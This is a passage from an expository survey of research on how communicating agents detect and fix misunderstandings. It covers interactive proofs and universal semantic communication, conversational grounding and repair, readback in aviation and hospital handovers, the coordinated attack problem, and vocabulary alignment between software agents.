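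Bob can use an interactive proof as his sensing function. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover, choosing some of the questions at random. A good prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

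Bob then proceeds as follows:

1. He picks an interpreter, meaning a program that turns his questions into messages to Alice and her replies into answers. He also picks a time limit and a candidate answer, "yes" or "no".
2. He runs an interactive proof that the candidate answer is right, using Alice's interpreted replies as the prover's answers.
3. He repeats the proof many times to make an accident unlikely. If most of the runs succeed, he accepts the candidate answer. Otherwise he moves on to the next combination.

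A wrong interpreter may turn Alice's replies into nonsense, but nonsense has almost no chance of proving a false claim. With the right interpreter, Alice can serve as the prover only if she can answer the verifier's questions as well as Bob's original one. Juba and Sudan therefore chose a PSPACE-complete problem, meaning that every other problem in PSPACE can be converted into it. Working out a prover's replies is a problem in PSPACE, so Bob can convert each of the verifier's questions into one that Alice can answer.

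Juba gives a more practical version, in which a user with little memory asks a cloud service to carry out a long computation and supply a record of all the steps. The user can't store the record, but it can check randomly chosen steps against the rules of the computation. After enough checks, it can be confident that the whole record is consistent.

Juba and Sudan also proved that their method cannot be extended to problems outside PSPACE. For any such problem and any strategy Bob might use, some Alice would help someone else but leave Bob with wrong answers. If Bob understood and trusted an all-powerful Alice, he could get the answer to any question. If he understood her but did not trust her, he could use interactive proofs to solve problems in PSPACE, but no others. He would face the same limit if he trusted her but did not understand her.

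In the abstract of a talk on this work, Sudan calls verifiability the essence of resolving misunderstandings. Goals that the user can verify include some it could not achieve without communicating, but they are much more restricted than goals in general. For example, someone who orders a translation into a language they cannot read cannot directly tell whether the translator understood the original.

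### The password lower bound

Trial and error can be extremely slow. Suppose a server ignores every message that does not begin with a certain string of k bits. The server is helpful, since a user that knows the string can use it, but a user that doesn't may have to try all 2<sup>k</sup> possibilities, because each failure rules out only one.

No cleverer method avoids this. Choose the password at random, and consider the user's first m messages. The probability that any of them contains the password is at most m/2<sup>k</sup>. If m = 2<sup>k−1</sup>, there is at least an even chance that every message fails, so the expected number of failures is at least

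½ · 2<sup>k−1</sup> = 2<sup>k−2</sup>.

This is an average over all passwords, so at least one password must cause that many failures. For a 20-bit password, the bound is 262,144 failures, although anyone who knew the password could solve the problem by telling it to the user. The general bound that Goldreich and colleagues prove is smaller, at 2<sup>(k−3)/2</sup>, because it also covers goals whose referee can postpone its verdict.

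They do not recommend using their universal strategies in practice. They present them as proofs that a user can overcome a misunderstanding at all.

### Goals that run for ever

Some goals have no natural end, such as printing documents in an office as they arrive. Goldreich and colleagues treat such a goal as an endless series of sessions, and count the user as successful if only finitely many sessions fail. The sensing function can then be weaker. It must output "no" infinitely often if the failures never end, and must eventually stop doing so if the user has a suitable strategy. The user moves to the next strategy whenever it gets a "no", and never has to be certain that it has found the right one.

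Sensing is still sufficient for goals of this kind, but it is no longer necessary. Suppose the user gets a new document every day, and the day counts as a success if the printer produces the right page at some point, whatever else it prints. On the first day the user tries the first strategy on its list, on the second day the first two, and so on. If the fifth strategy suits the printer, every day from the fifth onwards is a success. If there are only eight formats, the user could print every document in all eight.

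The user receives no feedback and never learns which page was right. The method relies on a very lenient goal and would fail if wrong pages counted as errors. Even when a user could succeed without sensing, a good sensing function can limit how many sessions fail before the user settles on a strategy that works.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Trial and error also requires that the user can recover from its errors, and the theory largely builds this requirement into its definitions. In the main results, a server counts as helpful only if some strategy achieves the goal with it from every state in which earlier attempts might have left the server and the environment. If a file in the wrong format could permanently jam the printer, no strategy would succeed from the jammed state, so the printer would not count as helpful and the theorems would not apply to it.

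For finite goals, Goldreich and colleagues make an exception for "doomed" states, in which the session is about to end whatever the user does, because no strategy could succeed from them. In most of their examples, the user ends the session by sending a final message, so it can hold that message back until the sensing function outputs "yes". The function has to predict the referee's verdict before the session ends, since a warning afterwards would be useless.

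This arrangement suits someone who can work on an answer for as long as necessary before handing it in. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators needed a check that worked during the flight, because the spacecraft would reach Mars on a certain day whether or not they had found their mistake.

Resetting the server limits the harm from mistakes. After a reset, an earlier message in the wrong format no longer affects how the server behaves, though the paper is still wasted. The user can also set itself small practice tasks, such as printing one test page before a 300-page report. Goldreich and colleagues show that the number of errors can then depend on the smallest tasks that expose the wrong strategies, however large the real tasks are. This result requires, among other conditions, that the user can reset the server and that practice does not affect the real work. It is a good reason to test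 an unfamiliar partner on something unimportant, but such tests do not help if the two interpretations differ only on tasks that are too dangerous or expensive to practise.

### Shared expectations

People who design servers seldom want to keep users out, so they are unlikely to choose a required string at random. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) gives the example of PostScript printers, which expect a file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". These ten characters are an obvious way for the designer to begin a PostScript file, but for a user that knows nothing about printers they amount to an 80-bit password, with about 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities.

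Juba and Sudan describe the designer's expectations by a probability distribution Q over user strategies. They measure the server's efficiency by T, the average time that a user drawn from Q needs to achieve the goal. The user has its own distribution P, its guess about the strategies that servers are likely to support. The agreement between the two is

α = Σ min(P(u), Q(u)), summed over all user strategies u.

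The value of α is 1 if the distributions are the same and 0 if they do not overlap. Juba and Sudan proved that a user that can sample strategies from P can achieve its goal in time polynomial in T/α.

For example, suppose a printer accepts formats A and B, and its maker expects 70 per cent of users to send A and 30 per cent to send B. The user gives A a probability of 20 per cent and an unsupported format, C, 80 per cent. The agreement is 0.2, and a user that picks a format at random each time will need five attempts on average. This average does not depend on how many other formats exist. A user that is unsure which of two theories describes what designers find natural can give each theory half of the probability, which slows it down only by a constant factor.

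These expectations play much the same role as common ground in conversation, and the user needs them. Juba and Vempala showed in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that a universal user can be fast with all the servers in a class only if a single distribution of strategies makes them all easy to use. It is less clear how to build servers that meet this condition. In 2013 Juba wrote that, except for trivial goals, nobody knew how to design servers that work well with a natural population of users.

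### Simple strategies and online learning

A password is hard to find because each failure eliminates only one candidate. A failure can eliminate many more if the possible strategies are simple rules with few possible replies. Suppose the user must answer each message with 0 or 1, and one of eight known rules always gives an acceptable answer. The user can give the answer that most of the remaining rules give. If the sensing function outputs "no", all the rules that gave that answer are wrong, so each failure eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. The user finds the right rule after at most three failures, compared with seven for the eight printer formats.

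Machine learning researchers know this problem as online learning. In each trial, a learner receives an example, makes a prediction and finds out whether it was right. Juba and Vempala proved that online learning and communication are equivalent when each session consists of a single message and reply and the sensing function responds at once. The unknown rule in the learning problem corresponds to the strategy that satisfies the sensing function. A learning method that makes at most m mistakes can be turned into a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors. The extra error arises because their definition of safety allows the sensing function to miss the last failure. Conversely, a universal user that makes at most m errors can serve as a learner that makes at most m mistakes.

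Efficient learning methods therefore become efficient ways of communicating. One such method works for rules that multiply each number in a message by a weight, add up the results, and give the reply 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With ten numbers per message, and weights and thresholds from −511 to 511, there are about 10<sup>33</sup> possible combinations of weights and threshold. But the number of errors the method makes grows only polynomially with how many numbers are in a message and how many bits are in each weight.

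The equivalence means that the limits of online learning also apply here, and they are severe when replies can be long. Suppose that messages and replies are 20-bit strings, and that each bit of the right reply depends on whether a certain subset of the message's bits contains an odd number of ones. If the user learns only whether its whole reply was acceptable, it will make more than 524,000 errors in the worst case. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit after each failure, it can learn with at most 400 errors.

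### Whether meaning is the goal achieved

Goldreich and colleagues identify the meaning of communication with the goal it achieves. They cite John Dewey and Ludwig Wittgenstein as predecessors. Wittgenstein imagined a language in which a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings one. If the builder gets the slab every time, it may seem pointless to ask whether the assistant really understood.

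Sudan makes a similar argument about programs in the slides for *Universal Semantic Communication* (2009). Alice wants to send Bob an algorithm, but they know different programming languages. Bob cannot always tell which algorithm she means, because another Alice might send the same bits to convey a different one. Sudan argues that Bob does not need to know, since algorithms he cannot tell apart are equally useful to him. This holds only if Alice's intention makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose two dispatchers say "left" to a delivery robot, but one of them means right. The robot turns the same way for both, so only one of the parcels arrives. The full theory avoids this mistake because the referee's verdict depends on where the parcel ends up.

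A safe sensing function shows that the effect was right, but not that the interpretations match. The two agents with opposite interpretations of "ka" and "mo" had perfect sensing but could not detect the difference, because it never affected the outcome. The user that prints every document in all eight formats achieves its goal without knowing which message the printer understood, so it would be odd to say that it had learned what the formats mean to the printer.

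Juba and Sudan wrote in 2007 that Bob's success does not and should not lead to the conclusion that he has learned Alice's language. In his slides, Sudan answers the question of whether Bob learns the language with "Formally No!" and "Functionally Yes!".

Functional success can be enough if the user keeps checking for failures. Suppose that two formats are identical for text and differ only for photographs. A user that has printed letters in the wrong format for a year will spoil its first photograph, notice the failure and switch. If the user can tolerate a spoiled photograph, it can rely on continued checking instead of a shared interpretation. But if the first failure would mean losing a spacecraft, the user needs to find the difference beforehand, perhaps by asking the other party what it understood.

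## Feedback in conversation: acknowledgement, readback and clarification

People check what others have understood as they talk, usually before anything depends on that understanding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an example from a recorded English conversation. Alan tries to ask Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers no only after that. Clark and Brennan say that Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet managed to ask it, because Barbara had not understood.

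### Grounding

Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It is the joint work by which speaker and listener establish that the listener has understood, so that the message becomes part of their common ground. It has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. When the presentation ends, the listener may be in any of four states:

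- The listener has not noticed that the speaker said anything.
- The listener has noticed, but has not heard the words correctly.
- The listener has heard the words correctly, but has not understood what the speaker meant.
- The listener has understood.

Weaver's technical problem lies between the second state and the third, and his semantic problem between the third and the fourth.

Clark and Brennan think that people stop working towards understanding, even if it is imperfect, when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The two may set different criteria. For example, a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may go on testing the child long after the child feels ready to start. Because the criterion concerns what people believe, two people can ground a message by this definition even if they have misunderstood each other.

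Clark and Brennan argue that speakers ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so unless the listener complains. This is sensible, since a listener who has not noticed a misunderstanding will not complain.

People also try to keep the combined effort of speaker and listener low. In another recorded conversation, a speaker unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" in a questioning tone. The listener says "yeah, Allegra", and the speaker carries on with the right name. This takes less effort than working out the name alone beforehand. Which method takes the least effort depends on the medium. A well-timed "okay" is almost effortless face to face, but may interrupt the other person in a typed chat.

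### What each kind of feedback reveals

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to move Wednesday's meeting forward two days. The manager means Monday, but some English speakers would take this to mean Friday. The assistant could give several kinds of feedback, listed roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence of how the assistant understood the instruction.

| Feedback | Example | What it can show |
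|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "OK." | The assistant noticed the message and believes they understood it. |
| Verbatim repeat | "Forward two days." | The assistant heard the right words. |
| Paraphrase | "So you want it earlier in the week." | How the assistant interprets the words. |
| Answer to a test case | Anna is away until Tuesday. Asked whether she can come, the assistant says no. | How the assistant applies the message to a case on which the two readings differ. |
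| Action | The calendar now shows the meeting on Monday. | What the message led the assistant to do. |

The difference between these forms can be put in numbers. Let the manager think it 70 per cent likely that the assistant understood "Monday" and 30 per cent likely that the assistant understood "Friday". The assistant is equally likely to say "OK" in either case, say with probability 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "Monday" after an "OK" is

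(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7,

so the manager has learned nothing about the day. Now suppose that the assistant gives a paraphrase that fits Monday. An assistant who understood "Monday" would do so with probability 0.9, and one who understood "Friday" with probability 0.1, perhaps through a slip of the tongue. The probability of "Monday" becomes

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95.

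Like the "OK", a verbatim repeat does not show which reading the assistant has chosen, because the assistant would repeat "forward two days" under either one. Verbatim readback checks only whether the words were received correctly, so it would have exposed a mishearing such as "four days" for "two days".

Repeating a message back is sometimes all the confirmation people need. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time. A caller with the right digits can dial them without interpreting them further.

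Repeating a word shows that the listener heard it, but not that they can tell which things it applies to. In *Reciprocal Learning via Dialogue Interaction*, Fernández, Larsson and colleagues quote a girl learning words who says "mittens" and whose father corrects her with "gloves". She repeats "gloves", and he then explains that gloves have separate fingers and mittens do not.

Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2022) argue in *Mechanisms of alignment* that a listener who says "mhm" indicates a belief that both people represent the message in the same way. The acknowledgement conveys only the listener's belief, and such beliefs are not very reliable if people overestimate how many others share their concepts as much as Marti and colleagues found.

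The table's ranking differs from the well-known one that Clark and Edward Schaefer proposed in 1989. They put verbatim display at the top, above a demonstration of what the listener has understood, and put acknowledgement above starting a relevant next turn. Kruijff-Korbayová (2008), in *Grounding*, also lists acknowledgement above a relevant next turn. Verbatim display is probably the best evidence that the listener received the words. But a relevant answer usually shows what the words meant to the listener better than "uh huh" does, since someone can say "uh huh" to anything.

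No ranking of types of feedback holds in every case, because feedback can distinguish between interpretations only if it would differ between them. Asking whether someone who is away all week can come to the meeting is a useless test, since the answer is no on either day. Even an action can be uninformative. If the assistant only books a bigger room, the manager still doesn't know which day the assistant has in mind.

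### Repair

When listeners notice a problem, they can ask about it, starting an exchange that linguists call repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied how listeners start repair in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They searched 48.5 hours of recorded everyday conversation between families and friends for every time a listener started repair, and found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes.

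Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three basic ways of asking, which made up 92 per cent of cases on average:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", does not identify the problem.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of the message.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation and asks the speaker to confirm it.

These forms give the speaker different amounts of evidence. "Huh?" shows that something went wrong, but not what. "Who?" implies that the listener grasped the rest. Like a paraphrase, an offer lets the speaker compare the listener's interpretation with the intended one. Some offers, however, only repeat what the listener thinks they heard.

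Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to choose the most specific repair request they can. Open requests made up an estimated 39 per cent of cases in ordinary conditions, but 78 per cent when noise had interfered with the message. On average, the request and the reply together were about as long as the single turn they repaired.

The count of one repair every 1.4 minutes includes trouble with hearing and omits misunderstandings that the listener failed to notice, so it does not measure how often people misunderstand each other. A speaker can catch some of these unnoticed misunderstandings when the reply does not fit. In a Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She then explains that she wants to know where he lives. This kind of repair depends on the misunderstanding producing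 a strange reply. If the assistant had thought the meeting was on Friday and answered "I'll tell everyone", the manager could not have detected the mistake from the reply.

Rank can affect who does the checking. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* (Sidnell and Vũ, 2024) examined 96 cases of repair from conversations in Hanoi. People senior to their partner regularly said "huh?", which left the work to the junior. Juniors rarely said it, and often repeated what the senior had said and asked for confirmation, even when the senior had just answered the junior's own question. The same forms were available to everyone, so the finding is compatible with a universal set of techniques, but it qualifies the idea that all speakers choose among them in the same way. A senior person's "huh?" may also be weaker evidence of how much they understood than a friend's would be.

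Repair also needs a speaker who is still there to answer. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) examined 3,750 online discussions in 25 communities. Someone started a repair in 58 per cent of them, but 45 per cent of these attempts received no reply.

### Experiments with and without feedback

Recordings of conversation show that people use feedback, but not how much worse they would do without it. In 1951 the psychologists Harold Leavitt and Ronald Mueller measured the difference by having instructors describe patterns of rectangles for students to draw. Depending on the condition, the students gave no feedback, could be seen but not heard, could answer only yes or no, or could speak freely. With more feedback, students drew the patterns more accurately and were more confident in their drawings. Free feedback took longer, so some of the gain may have come from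 fuller instructions rather than the questions themselves. Even without feedback, people improved with practice.

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had one student, the director, tell another, the builder, how to assemble ten small Lego models that only the director could see. Twenty-eight pairs could talk freely. For half of these pairs, chosen at random, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. In ten other pairs, the director taped the instructions and the builder worked from the recording later, and could pause and rewind it.

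| | Talking, blocks visible | Talking, blocks hidden | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Average time to build a model | 90 seconds | about 3 minutes | about 4 minutes |

Builders who worked from tapes took longer than the pairs who talked and still made about eight times as many errors, so extra time cannot explain the advantage of talking. But Clark and Krych describe random assignment only for the barrier, not for the tapes. Taping also removed both the builder's chance to ask and the director's chance to adjust. The director seems to have mattered a great deal, because a second builder who used the worst tape, which had already led to errors in all ten models, got nine of them wrong.

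The comparison between visible and hidden blocks is cleaner because the researchers assigned the pairs at random. Seeing the blocks halved the time but made almost no difference to accuracy, with five faulty models out of 140 against seven. Pairs who could not share a view had to confirm each step in words. In the one model timed in detail, they spent 21 per cent of their time checking that a block was in the right place, compared with 5 per cent for pairs who could see the blocks. In one exchange, the director asked for a short blue block, saw the builder silently pick one up and went straight on to say where it should go. Seeing each other's faces had no measurable effect.

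Builders often held a block just above where they thought it belonged and waited for the director to say whether it was right. These pauses made up about 40 per cent of the actions that Clark and Krych coded in a sample of models. They gave the director nearly all the evidence that placing the block would have given, while the builder could still move it. When an action would be hard to undo, agents can rehearse it in this way instead of using the trial and error that goal-oriented communication relies on.

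The experiment is less informative about lasting misunderstandings, because the director had the finished model for comparison and could easily see any difference. People discussing whether a case is "high-risk" have no such model.

### Readback in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers mostly work by radio and cannot watch each other's actions as the Lego directors did, so pilots must read back important instructions, such as a new altitude, and controllers must listen for mistakes. Kim Cardosi's analyses of recordings from American control facilities in the 1990s found readback errors in response to about 1 per cent of messages or fewer. Controllers caught many of these errors but not all, and each one they caught is direct evidence that readback can stop a transmission error. However, the recordings don't allow a comparison with flying without readback, and comparing words doesn't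 reveal when a pilot repeated an instruction correctly but misinterpreted it.

Before the 1977 Tenerife collision, which killed 583 people, an acknowledgement left a misunderstanding uncorrected. The controller gave a KLM aircraft its route clearance, which covered what to do after take-off but did not permit take-off. The first officer read the clearance back and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller apparently took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position. He said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but another transmission at the same moment drowned out most of what followed the "OK". The captain had already begun to take off towards a Pan Am aircraft on the same runway. Both sides had exchanged the route clearance, but they differed over whether the aircraft could take off, and the "OK" was consistent with both views.

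In 1989 a controller near Kuala Lumpur cleared a Flying Tiger cargo aircraft to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew heard "to four zero zero" and read back "four zero zero". The controller missed this evidence of the error and did not correct them, and the aircraft hit a hill. If the crew had read back "to four zero zero", the error might have been hidden, since the phrase sounds the same as "two four zero zero". Saying "two thousand four hundred feet" would have avoided the ambiguity.

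### Handovers in hospitals

Doctors face a similar problem when one shift hands its patients over to the next. The I-PASS programme gives these handovers a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains that in the last step the receiver summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the key actions. This is closer to a paraphrase than to a pilot's readback, although researchers often call it readback too.

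In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) measured errors across 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals, for six months before and six months after the hospitals introduced a handover programme. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Injuries that better communication could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had become safer in general or had started to record fewer incidents. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

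The study gives reasonable evidence that the whole programme helped, although it had no control group and the nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started. It cannot show how much the receiver's synthesis contributed, because the hospitals introduced it along with the fixed order, a two-hour workshop, role-playing, observation by senior staff and a poster campaign. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from identifying which parts were essential.

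The results from individual hospitals are also evidence against readback being the main reason errors fell. Its use rose significantly at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although this could be chance. Harvard Medical School reports a later study in which receivers gave a good synthesis in 83 per cent of handovers, up from 31 per cent, and injuries and other adverse events fell by 47 per cent. Summaries by the outgoing staff also improved greatly in that period, so this study does not isolate the effect of readback either. A trial to isolate it would have to give every ward the same training and assign only some wards to use readback.

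### Whether feedback needs feedback

A reply can be misunderstood just as the original message can. In Weaver's example, Mr. X assures Mr. Y that he understands, but may have misunderstood the question. Clark and Brennan raise a related problem. If every utterance needs evidence that it was understood, and that evidence is another utterance, then "uh huh" needs a reply, that reply needs another, and the conversation never ends.

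They answer that some evidence of understanding does not need a separate acceptance. Someone who answers a question shows that they understood it and also moves on to the next contribution. When a library user repeats a book number and the librarian says "yes", the user's "thanks very much" both accepts the "yes" and begins to close the exchange. A listener can also show understanding without words, by continuing to pay attention.

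This explains why conversations end, but not why the parties should be right to think they understand each other at that point. The figure of 0.95 for the paraphrase assumes that the manager and assistant agree on what "earlier in the week" means. If the assistant also had "earlier" and "later" swapped, the paraphrase would fit the manager's meaning exactly when the assistant had the wrong day in mind. Similarly, the delivery robot with "left" and "right" swapped could paraphrase any number of instructions without exposing its error, provided it swapped every related word consistently.

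A second, independent paraphrase as good as the first would raise the probability of "Monday" from 0.95 to about 0.995. But if the assistant repeats the first paraphrase, or uses another that depends on the same doubtful word, the two are not independent and the manager should hardly become more confident.

A better response is to look for evidence that does not depend on the doubtful words, such as evidence from sensing. If the manager looks at the calendar, nobody has to settle what a reply meant, so the regress stops in that case. But as with the agents that used "ka" and "mo" in opposite senses, success in one case does not show that the parties would agree in others.

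### The coordinated attack problem

Another objection applies even when everyone understands every word. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends word to attack at dawn, but does not want to attack unless he knows the message arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement, but he does not know whether it arrived. The first can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then he does not know whether that message arrived.

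No number of messengers removes the generals' uncertainty. Suppose they had a rule under which they sometimes attack and neither ever attacks alone. Let n be the smallest number of delivered messages that can lead to an attack. If n is above zero, the general who sent the last message gets no reply to it, so he cannot tell whether it arrived and will attack even if it was lost. Since neither attacks alone, the other general must then attack too, after only n − 1 delivered messages, which contradicts the choice of n. So n must be zero, meaning that they would attack even if no messenger got through. But then the second general would be attacking without having heard of any plan.

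The generals cannot reach common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each acknowledgement that arrives adds one level, but no finite number of them completes the series. The same objection applies to grounding, because it aims at mutual belief, which has the same endless structure. Two people on a bad telephone line could never ground anything if grounding required certainty.

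Clark's standard of sufficiency suggests the reply, which is to accept a small risk. Let each messenger have a 90 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others. The first general sends three at once with the same order and attacks at dawn whatever happens. The second attacks if at least one arrives. The plan fails only if the enemy captures all three, which has a probability of

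0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

No acknowledgement is necessary. Once the order arrives, the second general is certain of the plan, and the first is 99.9 per cent sure that it arrived. The second knows that the first is this confident, the first is 99.9 per cent sure that the second knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this common p-belief, with p = 0.999 here. It has as many levels as common knowledge, but each level requires only a high probability.

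Sending the same order with three messengers helps it arrive if one is captured, but doesn't prevent the generals from interpreting it differently. If one takes "dawn" to mean first light and the other takes it to mean sunrise, they will attack half an hour apart. Having one of the messengers specify how bright the sky should be would do more to prevent this than repeating the order.

How much checking is sufficient depends on what a mistake would cost. In the example of the meeting, let L be the cost of the assistant's choosing the wrong day. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.3L. If the manager asks for a paraphrase and corrects the assistant whenever it does not fit, a mistake remains only if the assistant has the wrong day in mind and gives a fitting paraphrase anyway. The expected loss is then

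0.3 × 0.1 × L = 0.03L.

The paraphrase is worth asking for if the 0.27L it saves outweighs the effort of asking and making any corrections. The calculation depends on the estimated probability of a misunderstanding, so a manager who put that at 3 per cent instead of 30 would value the check at a tenth of its real worth.

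## Learning a partner's vocabulary and translating between internal codes

A manager can ask an assistant to paraphrase "forward two days" because the assistant knows almost every other word in the conversation. Agents that share few or no words cannot ask each other what they mean, but they can still work out a mapping between their vocabularies if they have other evidence, such as the rules of a task they both know.

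### Learning words from the rules of a task

Atencia and Schorlemmer (2012), in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, describe a customer's software agent that books a trip through a travel agency's software agent. The customer's agent uses the words "accommodation" and "single" where the agency's uses "hotel" and "oneWay". Both know how such a dialogue can unfold. At the start, the agency's agent expects a request for either a flight or a hotel, so it has only two possible readings of "accommodation". It picks one at random and continues the dialogue. If both agents later confirm that the dialogue has ended properly, it records the readings it used and favours them in future.

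Dialogue can reveal matches between terms that the words alone do not. Three existing programs for matching ontologies failed to connect "accommodation" with "hotel", and two of them connected "accommodation" with "account". In simulations with randomly generated dialogues, pairs of agents needed at most 256 practice dialogues to reach a success rate of about 80 per cent.

This method ignores failed dialogues, because an agent cannot tell which interpretation caused the failure. It also needs a fixed order of messages and an agreed way to report success. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) drops both requirements. Its agents share only a set of rules, such as "a customer gives a size only after the waiter asks for one", and learn from each word as it arrives.

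An agent assigns a weight to each possible reading of a foreign word. When the word arrives, the agent checks which readings the rules permit at that point. It multiplies the weights of the permitted readings by 1 + r and those of the others by 1 − r, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. In the experiments, r was 0.3.

For example, an English-speaking waiter program receives the word "birra" from an Italian customer program and considers the meanings "beer", "wine" and "pint". The first time, the waiter has just asked what the customer would like to drink, but not what size, so the rules exclude "pint". The second time, the task is different, and customers may order wine only after food. The customer has not ordered food, so the rules permit only "beer".

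| Weight of each reading of "birra" | beer | wine | pint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the first order | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| After the second order | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

To save time, the agents in the experiments did not update readings that were less likely than the one they chose, so they would have skipped "pint" the second time.

The agent does not rule out a forbidden reading completely, because an earlier mistake may have made the right reading look impossible. If the waiter has misread "acqua" as "wine", and the rules forbid ordering two alcoholic drinks, "beer" will seem the wrong reading of "birra". In Chocron and Schorlemmer's second method, the update therefore depends on which rule the reading would break. If the rule concerns two of the customer's words, the agent lowers its confidence in both readings, and the surer it is of one, the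 more it lowers its confidence in the other. Chocron and Schorlemmer's 2020 version restates the update using Bayes' theorem and adds an estimate of how likely it is that both agents have read everything correctly so far.

The researchers tested the two methods on random sets of rules for a ten-word vocabulary. They counted how many dialogues each pair of agents needed before it interpreted about 80% of the words correctly.

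| Number of rules | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | more than 200 | 187 | 101 | 47 |
| Method that checks which rule was broken | 139 | 87 | 57 | 33 |

More rules help because they exclude more readings. Learning slows as the agents improve, since they make fewer mistakes to learn from. With 80 words, checking which messages the rules permitted took too long for the researchers to run enough tests.

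The method cannot distinguish two words when the same rules apply to both. If every rule about beer also holds for wine, the waiter will never learn which is which, just as the delivery robot could not discover from its rules that it had "left" and "right" swapped. The experiments relied on the assumptions that new tasks would keep arriving until the rules determined the meaning of every word, that both agents knew the same rules, and that each word had exactly one counterpart.

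### Recipes in two languages

In *Vocabulary Alignment for Collaborative Agents*, Chocron and Pareti (2018) tried the approach on 327 pairs of English and Spanish recipes from wikiHow. Two agents cooked together, and each reported in its own language which steps it had finished.

Their example of making tea shows how the rules can mislead. "Get a tea bag" and "get hot water" must both come before "add the tea bag in the cup", but either can come first. Agents that confuse the first two steps can therefore end up with two tea bags and no water, yet record the recipe as finished. When agents learned translations of whole sentences, they almost never completed a recipe correctly. Learning individual words worked much better, because "tea" and "water" appear in many recipes and a swap that fits one recipe usually fails in another. After about 100 practice recipes, these agents overtook agents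 that used an Oxford dictionary, and with enough practice they completed nearly 80 per cent of recipes correctly.

Chocron and Pareti judged success against a translation they had prepared partly by hand, which the agents did not have. When they checked 400 of the learned word pairs, only 64 per cent were right. Some of the errors were harmless. "Xanthan gum" is "goma xantana" in Spanish, and the two words always appeared together, so an agent could match "xanthan" with "goma" and still fetch the right ingredient. The researchers consider the learned vocabulary good enough for cooking together, but not for translating a recipe from scratch.

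LLM agents share so much vocabulary from the start that they seldom need to learn this way. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* found that they hardly adapt their wording to a particular partner.

### Building a vocabulary without feedback

The waiter and the customer already have vocabularies, and they can use the rules to tell when a reading is wrong. Agents with no vocabulary face a more basic difficulty, because an agent that can confirm another's guess by pointing at the right object can already convey what the new word was meant to convey. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, show that a population can develop a vocabulary without such feedback. Its members must expect much the same topics but differ in how they use signals.

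In each exchange in the model, one agent picks a topic and sends a signal. The situation has already made some topics seem more likely than others to both agents. The receiver combines these expectations with its memories of the signal to choose an interpretation. It never finds out whether the interpretation is right, but stores it as if it were, while its older memories fade.

An example with two agents and two competing signals shows why differences help. Suppose one agent uses the first signal for a topic 80 per cent of the time and the other uses it 60 per cent of the time. Both move towards their average of 70 per cent. In the model, each agent moves at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its own rate of use. That is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second, so the second rises faster than the first falls, and the average use of the already more popular signal goes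 up. If both agents had started at 70 per cent, the average would not have changed.

For a large, well-connected population whose situations give only weak hints about the topic, Blythe and Fisch derive the condition

λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)).

Here λ is the rate of forgetting, and α is how much variation in signalling the agents expect at the start. C measures how much the likely topics change from one exchange to the next, A how well the two agents' expectations agree, and V how much agents differ in their use of signals. C, A and V are each at most 1, and V develops by chance as the agents interact. If V is zero, the right-hand side cannot be positive and no vocabulary emerges. If V is 0.5, A must be greater than one third for one to emerge.

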